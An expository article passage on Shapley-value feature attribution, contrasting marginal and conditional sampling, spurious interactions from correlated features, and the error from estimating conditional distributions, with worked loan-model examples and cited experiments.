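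$$\phi_1 = x_1 - \tfrac{r}{2}x_2, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{r}{2}x_2.$$

At (1, 2) with $r = 0.8$, the ignored feature $x_2$ gets 0.8, while $x_1$, which determines the output, gets 0.2. Learning $x_2$ adds nothing when $x_1$ is known, so the interaction term of −1.6 cancels the main effect of $x_2$. The Shapley value splits this interaction equally between the two features, which leaves $x_2$ with half of its main effect and lowers the attribution of $x_1$ by the same amount. Whether an unused feature should get any credit depends on the purpose of the explanation.

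### Where the interaction comes from

For $x_1 + x_2$, the main effect of $x_1$ is $x_1 + r x_1$, where $r x_1$ is the prediction of $x_2$ from $x_1$. Likewise, the main effect of $x_2$ is $x_2 + r x_2$. The sum of the main effects therefore includes both terms in full, plus the two predictions, which count part of each term a second time. Once both values are known, the predictions are unnecessary, so the interaction term subtracts them. At (1, 2), the predictions are 0.8 and 1.6, so the interaction term is $-2.4$.

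If the correlation is −0.8, the main effects at (1, 2) are only 0.2 and 0.4, because a high value of one feature predicts a low value of the other. They sum to 0.6, which is less than the function's value, and an interaction term of +2.4 makes up the difference.

The same reasoning works for any additive function of two features, $f = g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2)$. Under conditional sampling,

$$I_{12} = -\big(\mathbb{E}[g_2(X_2) \mid x_1] - \mathbb{E}[g_2(X_2)]\big) - \big(\mathbb{E}[g_1(X_1) \mid x_2] - \mathbb{E}[g_1(X_1)]\big).$$

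Each bracket is a prediction of one feature's term from the other feature. The first depends only on $x_1$ and the second only on $x_2$, so this interaction term is additive. If we moved its two parts into the main effects, the main effects would again be $g_1$ and $g_2$, up to constants. We could not split a term such as $x_1 x_2$ this way.

Both brackets are zero if the features are independent, but not necessarily if they are only uncorrelated. Suppose $x_1$ is standard normal and a fair coin toss sets $x_2$ to either $x_1$ or $-x_1$. The features are uncorrelated, and $x_1 + x_2$ has no spurious interaction because knowing one feature does not change the mean of the other. For $x_1^2 + x_2^2$, however, each feature determines the other's term exactly, and the interaction term is $2 - x_1^2 - x_2^2$. At (2, −2), the interaction term is −6 and the function's output is 8.

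*InstaSHAP* proves that when features are correlated, the functions without conditional interactions are only a subset of the additive functions. With two correlated normal features, only constant functions have no conditional interactions. Any term $g_2(x_2)$ is a sum of Hermite polynomials, a standard family for normal variables. Averaging the degree-$n$ polynomial over $x_2$ given $x_1$ produces the same polynomial in $x_1$ multiplied by $r^n$, where $r$ is the correlation, which shrinks every nonconstant polynomial but never removes it.

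With more features, spurious higher-order interactions also appear. Take $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$, with a correlation of 0.8 between every pair, at the input (1, 1, 1). Each main effect is 2.6, each pairwise interaction is −2.31, and the three-way interaction is +2.13. The pairwise terms subtract too much of what all three features share, so the three-way term adds some of it back, as when counting the members of three overlapping sets.

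### False about the function, true about the data

As a description of the function, the interaction is spurious. Raising $x_1$ by 1 raises $x_1 + x_2$ by 1, whatever the value of $x_2$. The arithmetic is nevertheless correct. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that each value function corresponds to one way of writing $f$ as a sum of terms for groups of features, provided that $v(S)$ depends only on the kept values and equals $f$ when all of them are known. For $r = 0.8$, marginal sampling corresponds to $x_1 + x_2$ and conditional sampling to

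$$1.8x_1 + 1.8x_2 - 0.8(x_1 + x_2),$$

which is the same function.

The interaction term reflects real redundancy in the data. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ has a variance of $2 + 2r = 3.6$. Knowing either feature alone explains $(1+r)^2 = 3.24$ of that variance, or 90%. Knowing both explains all 3.6, which is 2.88 less than the sum of the two separate amounts.

This shortfall could in principle come from the function or from the data. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, show how to separate the two. They study how well features predict an outcome over a whole dataset, and they start from the variance that two features explain together minus what each explains alone. They then fit the best additive function $g_1 + g_2$ to the optimal predictor and call the remainder $h$ the pure interaction. The difference in explained variance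 equals

$$\mathrm{Var}(h) - \big[\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[g_1 \mid X_2]) + \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[g_2 \mid X_1]) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(g_1, g_2)\big].$$

The additive fit is perfect for $x_1 + x_2$, so $h$ is zero. The bracket is 0.64 + 0.64 + 1.6 = 2.88, and the entire shortfall comes from dependence between the features.

Explained variances alone can't separate the effect of interaction from that of dependence. König and colleagues give the example $x_1 + x_2 + \sqrt6\,x_1x_2$ with a correlation of 0.5. Each feature alone explains exactly half of the variance, as it would for $x_1 + x_2 with independent features$. But the total variance is 10.5, to which the pure interaction contributes 2.7 and the dependence contributes −2.7, so the two cancel.

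*InstaSHAP* classifies an interaction as synergistic if the interaction term has a positive covariance with the model's output over the data, and as redundant if the covariance is negative. For $x_1 + x_2$ the covariance is $-2r(1+r)$. With $r = 0.8$ this is −2.88, so the interaction is correctly classified as redundant. With $r = -0.8$ it is +0.32, so the interaction is classified as synergistic. This fits the data, since each feature alone then explains 10% of the variance and the two together explain all of it, but it doesn't mean that the model does anything other than add the features.

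The sign of the interaction term at a single input is even less informative. With $r = 0.8$, the term is −2.4 at (1, 2) and +2.4 at (−1, −2), though the features are equally redundant at both inputs.

### Baseline, marginal and conditional decompositions

Fumagalli and colleagues place such results in a framework based on functional ANOVA, a statistical method for expressing a function as a constant plus main effects and interaction terms. The terms depend on the filling-in rule, so baseline, marginal and conditional sampling each have their own decomposition. For a linear function, marginal sampling gives the same decomposition as a baseline set at the mean, even when the features are dependent.

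Their general example is the linear function $\beta_1x_1 + \beta_2x_2$, with normal features that have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, and covariance $\sigma_{12}$. The conditional mean of the second feature is

$$\mathbb{E}[X_2 \mid x_1] = \mu_2 + \frac{\sigma_{12}}{\sigma_1^2}(x_1 - \mu_1).$$

Replacing the missing $x_2$ with its conditional mean $E[x_2 \mid x_1]$ gives $v(1)$, and subtracting $v(\varnothing) = \beta_1\mu_1 + \beta_2\mu_2$ from $v(1)$ gives the main effect of $x_1$. Subtracting the constant $v(\varnothing)$ and both main effects from $f$ leaves the interaction term.

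| Filling-in rule | Main effect of $x_1$ | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline $b$ | $\beta_1(x_1 - b_1)$ | 0 |
| Marginal | $\beta_1(x_1 - \mu_1)$ | 0 |
| Conditional | $\left(\beta_1 + \dfrac{\beta_2\sigma_{12}}{\sigma_1^2}\right)(x_1 - \mu_1)$ | $-\sigma_{12}\left[\dfrac{\beta_2(x_1-\mu_1)}{\sigma_1^2} + \dfrac{\beta_1(x_2-\mu_2)}{\sigma_2^2}\right]$ |

With means of 0, variances of 1 and both coefficients equal to 1, this is Bordt and von Luxburg's example. Setting $\beta_2$ to 0 gives the function that ignores $x_2$. In the formula, the spurious interaction grows with the coefficients and with the input's distance from the mean, so it can be large for the unusual cases that people want explained.

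The linear part of the loan model, $3x_1 - 2x_2$, only adds a term for each feature. But because income and debt have a correlation of 0.5, conditional sampling gives the applicant at (1, 2) an interaction term of −0.5 × (−2 + 6) = −2.

The full loan model also contains the product $x_1x_2$. Fumagalli and colleagues derive what such a product adds to each term. With standardized features and a coefficient of 1, it adds

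$$x_1x_2 + r - r(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$$

to the conditional interaction. For this applicant that is 2 + 0.5 − 2.5 = 0, so the conditional interaction is −2 whether or not the model contains the product. Under marginal sampling the product adds $x_1x_2 + r$, and the interaction rises from 0 to 2.5. Conditional sampling can therefore hide an interaction that the model has, as well as report one that it lacks.

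The framework's other choice is how much of the interaction terms to include in a feature's score. The "pure" effect is the main effect alone, the "partial" effect is the Shapley value, and the "full" effect is the change in the value function when the feature becomes known last. For an additive function, all three are equal under marginal sampling but can differ under conditional sampling. For $x_1$ in the sum $x_1 + x_2$ at (1, 2) with $r = 0.8$, conditional sampling gives a pure effect of 1.8, a partial effect of 0.6 and a full effect of −0.6. The full effect is negative because the expected value of $x_1$ is 1.6 when $x_2$ is known to be 2. Learning that $x_1$ is only 1 therefore lowers the expected output, even though $x_1$ adds 1 to the sum.

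Under conditional sampling, a feature that the function doesn't use can have nearly the same main effect as the features it does use. Fumagalli and colleagues consider four standard normal features and the function $2x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_3 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$, at an input with every feature equal to 1. If every pair of features has a correlation of 0.9, the conditional main effect is 6.5 for each of the three features in the function and 6.4 for the unused fourth feature. The full effect of the fourth feature is 0, because it adds nothing once the other three are known.

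### When Shapley values recover the terms of a model

The previous section mentioned that marginal Shapley values recover the curves of an additive model. Bordt and von Luxburg's theorem is more general. It covers functions that are sums of terms with at most $n$ features each, and explanations that give a score to every group of up to $n$ features. For $n = 1$ these scores are the ordinary Shapley values. The explanation recovers a version of the function's terms under either of two conditions:

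- the method uses marginal sampling, with any dependence between the features;
- the method uses conditional sampling and the features are independent.

For an additive function $f = \sum_i g_i(x_i)$, the proof is short. Under marginal sampling, adding feature $i$ to any set $S$ replaces the average of its term with the actual value, and no other term changes. The value function therefore rises by

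$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) = g_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}[g_i(X_i)].$$

This does not depend on $S$, so it is also the average over all orders, which is the Shapley value. Under conditional sampling, the change is

$$g_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}[g_i(X_i) \mid x_S] + \sum_{j \notin S \cup \{i\}} \big(\mathbb{E}[g_j(X_j) \mid x_{S \cup \{i\}}] - \mathbb{E}[g_j(X_j) \mid x_S]\big).$$

Under conditional sampling, the average of the added feature's own term depends on the values of the features already in $S$, and adding the feature also changes the expected values of all the terms whose features are still missing. If the features are independent, these changes are zero and the conditional average equals the unconditional one.

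Marginal sampling does not help if the model contains higher-order interactions than the explanation can represent. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, consider $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$ with standardized features and a correlation of 0.3. At the input (1, −0.7), the marginal Shapley value of $x_1$ is 0 because its main effect of 0.4 cancels its half of the interaction, −0.4. An explanation that reports pairs separately would show both the main effect and the interaction.

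*InstaSHAP* suggests training an additive model on the same data and generally trusting the SHAP explanations if that model is as accurate as the black-box model. This check is too lenient for conditional sampling, which is the kind the paper studies. An additive model fits $x_1 + x_2$ perfectly, yet the conditional scores at (1, 2) are 0.6 and 2.4 instead of 1 and 2. The paper's theorem on strict inclusion already implies that such cases exist. The check is sounder under marginal sampling, because the recovery theorem then applies to every additive model.

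### Correlated samples are not enough to cause the effect

Correlated samples alone do not cause the spurious interaction, since other methods use them without producing it. One is an ordinary linear fit to all the features at once. Its slopes are $\Sigma^{-1}\mathrm{cov}(a, f(a))$, where $a$ is a random point in the sampling window and $\Sigma$ is the window's covariance matrix (see the section on window width). If $f$ is linear with coefficients $\beta$, then $\mathrm{cov}(a, f(a)) = \Sigma\beta$ and the slopes are exactly $\beta$. This requires only that no feature is an exact linear function of the others in the window.

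In the example with $r = 0.8$, each feature has a covariance of 1.8 with the output $x_1 + x_2$, so regressing the output on $x_1$ alone gives a slope of 1.8. This is the coefficient in the conditional main effect. Regressing the output on both features gives a slope of 1 for each. Statisticians call the extra 0.8 in the first slope omitted-variable bias. For normal features and a linear function, conditional sampling is equivalent to running a separate regression on each subset of the features.

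A linear fit is guaranteed to separate the features' effects in every window only when the function is linear. In a Gaussian window, it also separates them for smooth additive functions, because each slope equals the average slope of that feature's own term. In other windows, this can fail. For example, if the data lie on the curve $x_2 = x_1 + x_1^2$, the function $f = x_1^2$ equals $x_2 - x_1$ at every data point, so the fit gives a slope of −1 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, although $f$ does not depend on $x_2$.

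A second method compares four outputs of the model. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, measures the interaction between feature $i$ and all the others by drawing another input $z$ and computing

$$d = f(x) - f(z_i, x_{-i}) - f(x_i, z_{-i}) + f(z),$$

where $x_{-i}$ stands for all the features of $x$ except $i$. If $f$ is additive in feature $i$, so that $f(x) = g(x_i) + h(x_{-i})$, then

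$$d = [g(x_i) + h(x_{-i})] - [g(z_i) + h(x_{-i})] - [g(x_i) + h(z_{-i})] + [g(z_i) + h(z_{-i})] = 0.$$

The terms cancel for each $z$, so their average is zero whatever distribution $z$ comes from. For $x_1 + x_2$, with $x = (1, 2)$ and $z = (-1, 0.5)$, the sum is 3 − 1 − 1.5 − 0.5 = 0.

Oh tested this on $x_1 + x_2 + 5x_3x_4$, where $x_1$ and $x_3$ were strongly dependent, using a version of the formula for pairs of features. In one variant, Oh drew $z$ only from training cases similar to the input being explained. Pairs that do not interact still scored exactly zero when Oh explained the true function. Oh calls this variant conditional sampling, but it differs from the conditional value function because all four outputs use the same $z$.

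Baseline and marginal filling-in give additive functions no interaction because they use the same draws for every subset of known features. The conditional value function uses a different distribution for each subset. For $x_1 + x_2$ at (1, 2), the filled-in $x_2$ averages 0.8 when $x_1$ is known, and the filled-in $x_1$ averages 1.6 when $x_2$ is known. Both average 0 when neither is known. Because the averages change with the subset, the terms don't cancel, and the interaction is −(0.8 + 1.6) = −2.4.

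The generalized functional ANOVA, which Giles Hooker formulated for dependent features in 2007, also leaves additive functions without interactions, even though it uses the full correlated distribution. It requires each interaction term to be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller subset of its features. If $f$ is an additive function of two features, the interaction term is $f$ minus a constant and two main effects, so it is a function of $x_1$ plus a function of $x_2$. The requirement makes it uncorrelated with any such sum, including itself, so it must be zero. The conditional term $-0.8(x_1 + x_2)$ violates the requirement because its covariance with $x_1$ is −1.44.

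For a long time this decomposition was hard to compute for more than a few features. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, give an explicit set of building blocks for it. For each group of features, they multiply polynomials that each integrate to zero and divide the product by the group's joint density. Averaging over the data cancels the density, and because the polynomials integrate to zero, each block is uncorrelated with every function of a smaller subgroup. The decomposition can then be computed by estimating the blocks' coefficients with least squares. Because of the division by the density, the blocks become very large where data are sparse.

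Their theorem requires the features to lie in a bounded box where the density is everywhere above some positive constant, so that every combination of values can occur. Hiabu and colleagues point out that explanations based only on the region with data can attribute an effect to a feature that has no effect on the model. When all combinations can occur, the generalized decomposition avoids this for additive functions, and its terms for $x_1 + x_2$ are $x_1$ and $x_2$. But if the two features are always equal, the functions $x_1$ and $x_2$ give the same output for every case in the data, so no method based only on those cases can determine which feature the model uses.

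## Experiments comparing marginal and conditional sampling on tabular data

The formulas in the previous section apply to a known function and a known feature distribution. In practice, a trained model may contain interactions that the process behind the data lacks, and conditional sampling requires estimating a distribution from limited data. An interaction in a real explanation can therefore come from the trained model, the conditional definition or estimation error.

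### Four evaluations of the model

Oh developed the four-output interaction measure from the previous section as part of a method called localized case-based feature importance. For an explained input $x$, a feature $i$ and a background case $z$, the method computes

$$\text{in-context effect} = f(x) - f(z_i, x_{-i}),$$

$$\text{standalone effect} = f(x_i, z_{-i}) - f(z),$$

$$\text{effect of the rest} = f(z_i, x_{-i}) - f(z).$$

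The interaction is the in-context effect minus the standalone effect. All these quantities are then averages over many background cases.

In the loan model $3x_1 - 2x_2 + x_1x_2$, the applicant has income 1 and debt 2, and a background applicant has income −1 and debt 0. The model outputs 1 for the applicant and −3 for the background applicant. It outputs −9 for the applicant with the background applicant's income, and 3 for the background applicant with the applicant's income. Income has an in-context effect of 10, a standalone effect of 6 and an interaction of 4. Averaged over all applicants, these become 5, 2.5 and 2.5. The marginal SHAP score for income is 3.75, halfway between the averaged in-context and standalone effects.

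The method also labels how each feature acts. Income is "amplified" here because its effect is larger in context than alone. Debt is "gated" because the applicant's income weakens its effect without producing a similar effect itself. A "redundant" feature also loses some of its effect, but the other features reproduce at least half of what is lost. The remaining labels are "standalone", "reversed" and "inactive".

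An interaction value alone can't distinguish redundancy from gating. Suppose two independent features each exceed 0.5 half the time. In a redundant case, the model outputs 1 if either feature exceeds 0.5. At a point where both do, the marginal interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25. In a gated case, the model outputs 1 only if both features exceed 0.5. At a point where only one does, the marginal interaction is 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25. In Oh's tests on trained models, the labels identified 74% of redundant and 76% of gated cases. A rule that used only a feature's own Shapley value and its pairwise interaction identified none of either. The rule matched the labels once it also used the other features' Shapley values, so the useful information was the effect of those features, which ordinary Shapley methods can also supply.

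### Known functions and trained models

To check the interactions, Oh used eight functions of up to eight features. The features were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and all were independent except in the last scenario.

| Scenario | Function |
|---|---|
| Additive | $x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3 - x_4$ |
| Pair | $x_1 + x_2 + 5x_3x_4$ |
| Suppressor | $2x_1 - 5x_1x_2 + x_3$ |
| Two pairs | $3x_1x_2 - 3x_3x_4 + x_5$ |
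| Exclusive or | 1 if exactly one of $x_1$, $x_2$ is high, plus $0.5x_3$ |
| Three-way | $10x_1x_2x_3$ |
| Switch | $4x_1x_2$ if $x_5 > 0.5$, otherwise $x_1$ |
| Correlated | The "pair" function, with a correlation of 0.8 between $x_1$ and $x_3$ |

Oh first explained each function itself, then a random forest, an XGBoost model (a boosted tree ensemble) and a neural network, each trained on 3,000 slightly noisy cases. Each of the five repetitions covered 20 inputs. To score a pair of features, Oh swapped only those two and kept the other six at their values in the input being explained. Precision is the share of the $k$ top-scoring pairs that truly interact, where $k$ is the total number of interacting pairs.

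With marginal sampling, precision on the true functions was 0.998, and pairs that do not interact always scored zero. On the trained models, precision fell to 0.89 for the random forest, 0.91 for XGBoost and 0.86 for the neural network. k-SII, an index based on Shapley values, had slightly higher precision, at 0.94 to 0.95.

In the additive scenario, the data-generating function has no interactions, so any interactions in the models were introduced by training. The largest pairwise interaction averaged 0.069 standard deviations of the output for the random forest, 0.053 for XGBoost and 0.023 for the neural network. Sampling noise can't make the pairwise measure nonzero for an additive model, so these values show that the models are not additive. Someone auditing a model would want to see these interactions, but a scientist studying the data might mistake them for interactions in the data-generating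 function.

A trained model can also ignore a feature that the data suggest is relevant. When $x_2$ was a near-copy of $x_1$, the trained models relied mainly on one of the two, and the method labelled $x_2$ inactive in 72% of explanations of XGBoost. Conditional Shapley values would give some credit to an ignored copy, as the formulas for $f = x_1$ showed.

### The correlated scenario

For conditional sampling, Oh drew the background cases from the $k$ training cases nearest to the input being explained, with $k$ set by the user. Oh measured distance using only the two features most correlated with the feature under study.

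As the previous section showed, pairs that do not interact still score zero on the true function, because all four evaluations use the same draw. On the trained models, precision was 0.79 for the random forest and 0.84 for both XGBoost and the neural network. Only one pair interacts in this scenario, so the method ranked the right pair first for 79 of 100 inputs with the random forest. On average, 0.6 of the 27 other pairs ranked above the right one, so the misses were often narrow.

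These figures can't be subtracted from the marginal averages of 0.89, 0.91 and 0.86, because those averages cover all seven scenarios with interactions and the conditional figures cover only one. Oh writes that marginal sampling also found the true pair more accurately in the correlated scenario, but this doesn't show how large the difference was. It may be larger than the averages suggest, because the method fell behind k-SII mainly in the "two pairs" and "switch" scenarios, which lower only the marginal averages.

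The formula for a pair suggests why neighbours did worse. For a background case $z$, the interaction of $x_3$ and $x_4$ in the true function is

$$5(x_3 - z_3)(x_4 - z_4).$$

Neighbours that match the explained input on $x_1$ also tend to have a similar $x_3$. If they matched exactly on $x_1$, the typical distance between $x_3$ and its average replacement would fall from 0.29 to 0.18. The real interaction would shrink by nearly 40%, but the small interactions introduced by training might shrink less, so they could more easily exceed it. In this account, conditional sampling loses precision because it weakens a real interaction.

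The effect would be stronger if the interacting features were correlated, which this scenario does not test. In the loan model, the interaction with a background applicant is $(1 - z_1)(2 - z_2)$. When evaluating income, the method selects applicants with similar debt. If their debt is 2, the interaction is zero, even though the model multiplies income by debt.

This sampler narrows the sampling window and preserves some of the correlation. The experiment can show how an explanation changes when the background cases resemble the explained input, but it can't show the size of conditional SHAP's spurious interactions, because those arise from using a different group of cases for each set of known features.

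### Rankings on real data

Oh also compared the samplers on random forests trained on six real datasets, with 20 predictions each and 20, 50 or 200 neighbours. Kendall's $\tau$ measured the agreement between the two samplers' feature rankings. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they agree on the order of only half the pairs of features. For house prices in California, $\tau$ ranged from 0.47 to 0.58, which means the samplers put about three quarters of feature pairs in the same order. For American medical insurance charges, it ranged from 0.80 to 0.82, or about nine tenths of pairs. The overlap between the three highest-ranked features ranged from 0.50 to 0.93.

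Agreement generally rose with the number of neighbours, as expected, because a larger group looks more like the whole dataset. The rankings changed most for strongly correlated features, such as latitude and longitude in the housing data and acidity measurements in a wine dataset. Part of the disagreement is noise. With 100 background cases, the importance scores varied by about 8% between runs, enough to reorder features with nearly equal scores.

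The agreement between SHAP and LIME was 0.70 on the insurance data and 0.50 on the wine data. Changing the sampler altered the insurance ranking less than switching from SHAP to LIME did. On the wine data, the two changes altered the ranking by about the same amount.

The share of the explanation due to interactions changed little between samplers, by at most 0.07. This result does not extend to conditional SHAP, whose interaction terms also depend on correlations between features.

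The insurance model also has a large interaction. Smoking changed its predictions by an average of $8,207 in context. The interaction added an average of $7,198 to the standalone effect for seven smokers with a body-mass index of 30 or more, and subtracted $8,804 for those below 30. As a check, Oh switched each person's smoking status and left everything else unchanged. The resulting changes in prediction had a correlation of 0.96 with the in-context effects. Both calculations evaluate the model with one feature changed, so they confirm how the model behaves but don't show how smoking affects medical costs.

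### The error from estimating conditional distributions

Conditional Shapley values require much more than one group of neighbours. With eight features, there are 254 subsets that keep some features and leave out others, and each has its own conditional distribution. In *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023) tested how accurately different methods estimate the resulting expectations. They compared several approaches:

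- ignore the dependence and draw from the whole dataset, which gives marginal sampling;
- draw from training cases with similar values of the kept features;
- assume a family of distributions, such as the normal, and fit its parameters;
- train a generative model, such as a neural network that fills in any set of missing values;
- skip the drawing and train a regression that predicts the black box's output from the kept features, either one regression per subset or one for all subsets.

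The neighbour method again requires a bandwidth, because it weights each training case by a Gaussian function of its distance from the explained input, measured on the kept features. A narrow bandwidth leaves few cases with much weight, while a very wide one turns the method into marginal sampling.

Olsen and colleagues simulated eight normally distributed features, with a correlation of $\rho^{|i-j|}$ between features $i$ and $j$ and $\rho$ set to 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9. They trained models on 1,000 cases and explained the predictions for 250 others. Because they knew the distribution, they could compute the true conditional Shapley values as precisely as they liked and measure each method's average absolute error against them.

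Methods that assumed the correct distribution were usually the most accurate. For a linear model without interactions, separate linear regressions did best when the features were correlated, but they did poorly when the model included products of features. Marginal sampling was accurate at $\rho = 0$ and often the worst method at high correlation. With only 100 training cases, marginal sampling became relatively more accurate because the other methods had too little data to learn the dependence between features.

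The "error" of marginal sampling here is its distance from the conditional Shapley value. For a user who wants the marginal score, it is no error at all. Nor does the distance depend only on the correlation. For $\beta_1x_1 + \beta_2x_2$ with standardized features and correlation $r$, the conditional score of $x_1$ differs from the marginal one by

$$\frac{r}{2}(\beta_2x_1 - \beta_1x_2).$$

When both coefficients are 1 and the features are normal, the average size of this difference falls from 0.20 at $r = 0.5$ to 0.16 at $r = 0.9$, because the two values become nearly equal. When the coefficients are 1 and −1, the average rises from 0.35 to 0.70. The linear model in the simulations had coefficients of both signs, which makes large differences at high correlation more likely.

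On real data, the true conditional values are unknown. Olsen and colleagues therefore averaged the squared difference between the model's prediction $f(x)$ and the estimated $v(S)$ over test cases and subsets. In expectation, this equals the squared error in $v(S)$ plus a constant that is the same for every method, so a lower figure means a better estimate, but even a perfect estimate would not give a figure of zero. The table gives results for models that predict the age of abalone, the progression of diabetes, the quality of red wine and the probability of earning over $50,000.

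| Estimation method | Abalone, continuous features | Diabetes | Wine | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal draws | 8.67 | 0.203 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Weighted neighbours | 1.54 | 0.143 | 0.088 | – |
| Normal distribution | 1.35 | 0.127 | 0.118 | – |
| Burr distribution | 5.64 | – | 0.202 | – |
| Generative network (VAEAC) | 1.18 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Linear regression per subset | 1.68 | 0.126 | 0.146 | 0.043 |
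| Random forest per subset | 1.24 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
| One neural network for all subsets (earlier design) | 1.24 | 0.154 | 0.170 | 0.085 |

The abalone features are highly correlated, at 0.89 on average, and marginal draws did very badly. They scored 7.5 worse than the best method, which scored 1.17. Because the constant cancels when we subtract two figures in the same column, this gap implies that the marginal value typically differs from the conditional one by at least 2.7 in the units of predicted age.

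However, some conditional methods estimated the conditional value less accurately than marginal sampling, which ignores the dependence between features. This happened with the Burr distribution and the neural network on the wine data, and with the neural network on the income data. An explanation can therefore have the disadvantages of the conditional definition without estimating the conditional value well.

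No method performed best on every dataset. Fitting a separate random forest for each feature subset worked best on the wine data, where the explained model was also a random forest. Boosted trees were narrowly best on the income data, where the explained model was a boosted tree model. When the distribution is unknown, Olsen and colleagues recommend either regressions of the same form as the explained model or generative models.

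The more accurate methods can take a lot of computation. For the 14 income features, tuning and fitting a random forest for each of the 16,382 subsets took 98 days of processor time. Regressions are fast once trained. In one simulation, the normal-distribution method took 37 minutes to explain 250 predictions, while a flexible regression method took half a second after 100 seconds of training.

### From errors in the value function to errors in interactions

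An accurate Shapley value doesn't guarantee an accurate interaction term. With two features, the model's output at the explained input is known exactly, and a large dataset gives a good estimate of its average. The main errors are in $v(1)$ and $v(2)$. Call them $e_1$ and $e_2$. The Shapley value of the first feature is then off by

$$\tfrac12(e_1 - e_2),$$

while the interaction term is off by

$$-(e_1 + e_2).$$

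Errors in the same direction partly cancel in the Shapley value but add up in the interaction. Even if the errors are independent and equally large on average, the interaction's typical error is twice that of the Shapley value.

Underestimating a correlation can produce value-function errors in the same direction. For $x_1 + x_2$ at (1, 2), with a true correlation of 0.8 and an estimate of 0.6, the two errors are −0.2 and −0.4. The Shapley values change only slightly, from 0.6 and 2.4 to 0.7 and 2.3, but the interaction changes from −2.4 to −1.8. Olsen and colleagues also warn that errors in the value function may cancel in Shapley values. Their simulations measure the accuracy of Shapley values, so the results don't show how accurate the interactions are.

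### Sparse data

Sundararajan and Najmi examined the most direct estimate, which averages the model's predictions over training cases that share the kept values. They trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients. Of the ten features, the model used only body-mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Averaging over exactly matching patients gave nonzero scores to all seven unused features.

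Those scores alone don't prove an estimation error, because the exact conditional Shapley value can also be nonzero for an unused feature when features are correlated. Adding a tiny amount of random noise to every measurement gives a clearer test. The noise barely alters the true distribution, but it makes every value unique, so all ten features receive the equal split described in the first section. Such a large change in the scores can only come from how the conditional distribution is estimated.

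Accepting near matches helps, but the number of matches falls quickly as more features are kept. Suppose the ten features were independent and normal, and two patients matched on a feature if their values were within 0.1 standard deviations of each other. A patient with average values would match about 35 of 442 patients on one feature, about 3 on two features, and usually none on three features. Correlation between the features would raise these numbers. Sundararajan and Najmi tried tolerances of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations, and the scores differed between the two, visibly so for one of the unused blood measurements. They saw no clear way to choose the tolerance.

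With a wide tolerance, two methods that average over similar applicants err in opposite directions. In the loan model, the true conditional value with only the applicant's income known is 2.5. Sundararajan and Najmi average the scores of applicants with roughly similar incomes, which moves the estimate towards 0.5, the average score of all applicants. The neighbour method in the comparison by Olsen and colleagues gives the model the applicant's own income and takes only the debts from similar applicants, so its estimate moves towards the marginal value of 3.

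According to Chen and colleagues, marginal estimates are generally free of this kind of bias because they can fill in the missing values from real cases, without a model of how those values depend on the kept ones.

### Splitting a reported interaction

The loan model is simple enough that we can calculate all three parts of a reported interaction. The first part is the marginal interaction, which we attribute to the model because it is zero if the model is additive, although its size also depends on the population. The second is the difference between the exact conditional interaction and the marginal one, which comes from defining the interaction with conditional instead of marginal values. The third is estimation error, the difference between the estimated conditional interaction and the exact one. For example, if we estimate the conditional values by exact matching and no other applicant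 has the same income or the same debt, then $v(1)$ and $v(2)$ both equal the applicant's own score, and any resulting change in the interaction is estimation error.

| Model | Model's own interaction | Added by the conditional definition | Added by exact matching | Reported interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3x_1 - 2x_2$ | 0 | −2 | +3 | +1 |
| $3x_1 - 2x_2 + x_1x_2$ | 2.5 | −4.5 | +1.5 | −0.5 |

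The additive model appears to have a positive interaction, and the model that multiplies income by debt a negative one. For any model and any two features with unique values, exact matching gives an interaction equal to the average output minus the output at the explained input. This value therefore contains no information about how the features combine.

With a real model, the four-output measure can check whether the model itself contributes to the interactions in a conditional explanation. If the measure is zero for every pair of features over many background cases, the interactions probably come from the explanation's definition or from estimation. Running the same conditional estimator on an additive function of the same data would then show how large those two contributions can be together. Separating them requires knowing the data distribution, as in a simulation.

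Changing the estimator while keeping the model fixed partly checks for estimation error, because the exact conditional value does not depend on the estimator. If two conditional samplers give very different interactions, at least one estimate is poor. Agreement is weaker evidence that the estimates are good, since two samplers can share the same bias. Some software lets users swap one conditional sampler for another, for example *xplainfi* (2026), an R package for measuring feature importance over whole datasets.

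## Filling in removed parts of images and text

The income data in the previous section had only 14 features but 16,382 subsets to estimate. A small 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, and a 20-word film review has about a million subsets. Methods for images and text therefore usually remove a part in a simple way, by covering it with grey, blurring it, deleting the word or replacing it with a placeholder.

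Neighbouring pixels and words predict each other strongly, so a filler chosen without regard to its surroundings nearly always produces an off-distribution input. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, give the example of a freight car that a classifier recognized with a probability of 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey patch lowered this to 0.391. Greying out the background but not the car lowered it to 0.003, so the background would appear to matter more than the car. When they ran LIME on 200 photographs, the classifier labelled about a fifth of the greyed-out copies as jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom). Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan whose diagnosis changes from "tumor" to "healthy" when they black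 out irrelevant regions and leave the tumour visible.

Simple fillers can also leave too much information about the removed object. Agarwal and Nguyen covered only the bird in 1,000 bird photographs. A classifier still gave the right label for 26.4% of the photographs when they blurred the bird and for 13.3% when they greyed it out, probably because the outline remained. It was right for 8.9% when an inpainting network, which fills a gap with plausible content, replaced the bird with background.

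### An image method: conditional patches

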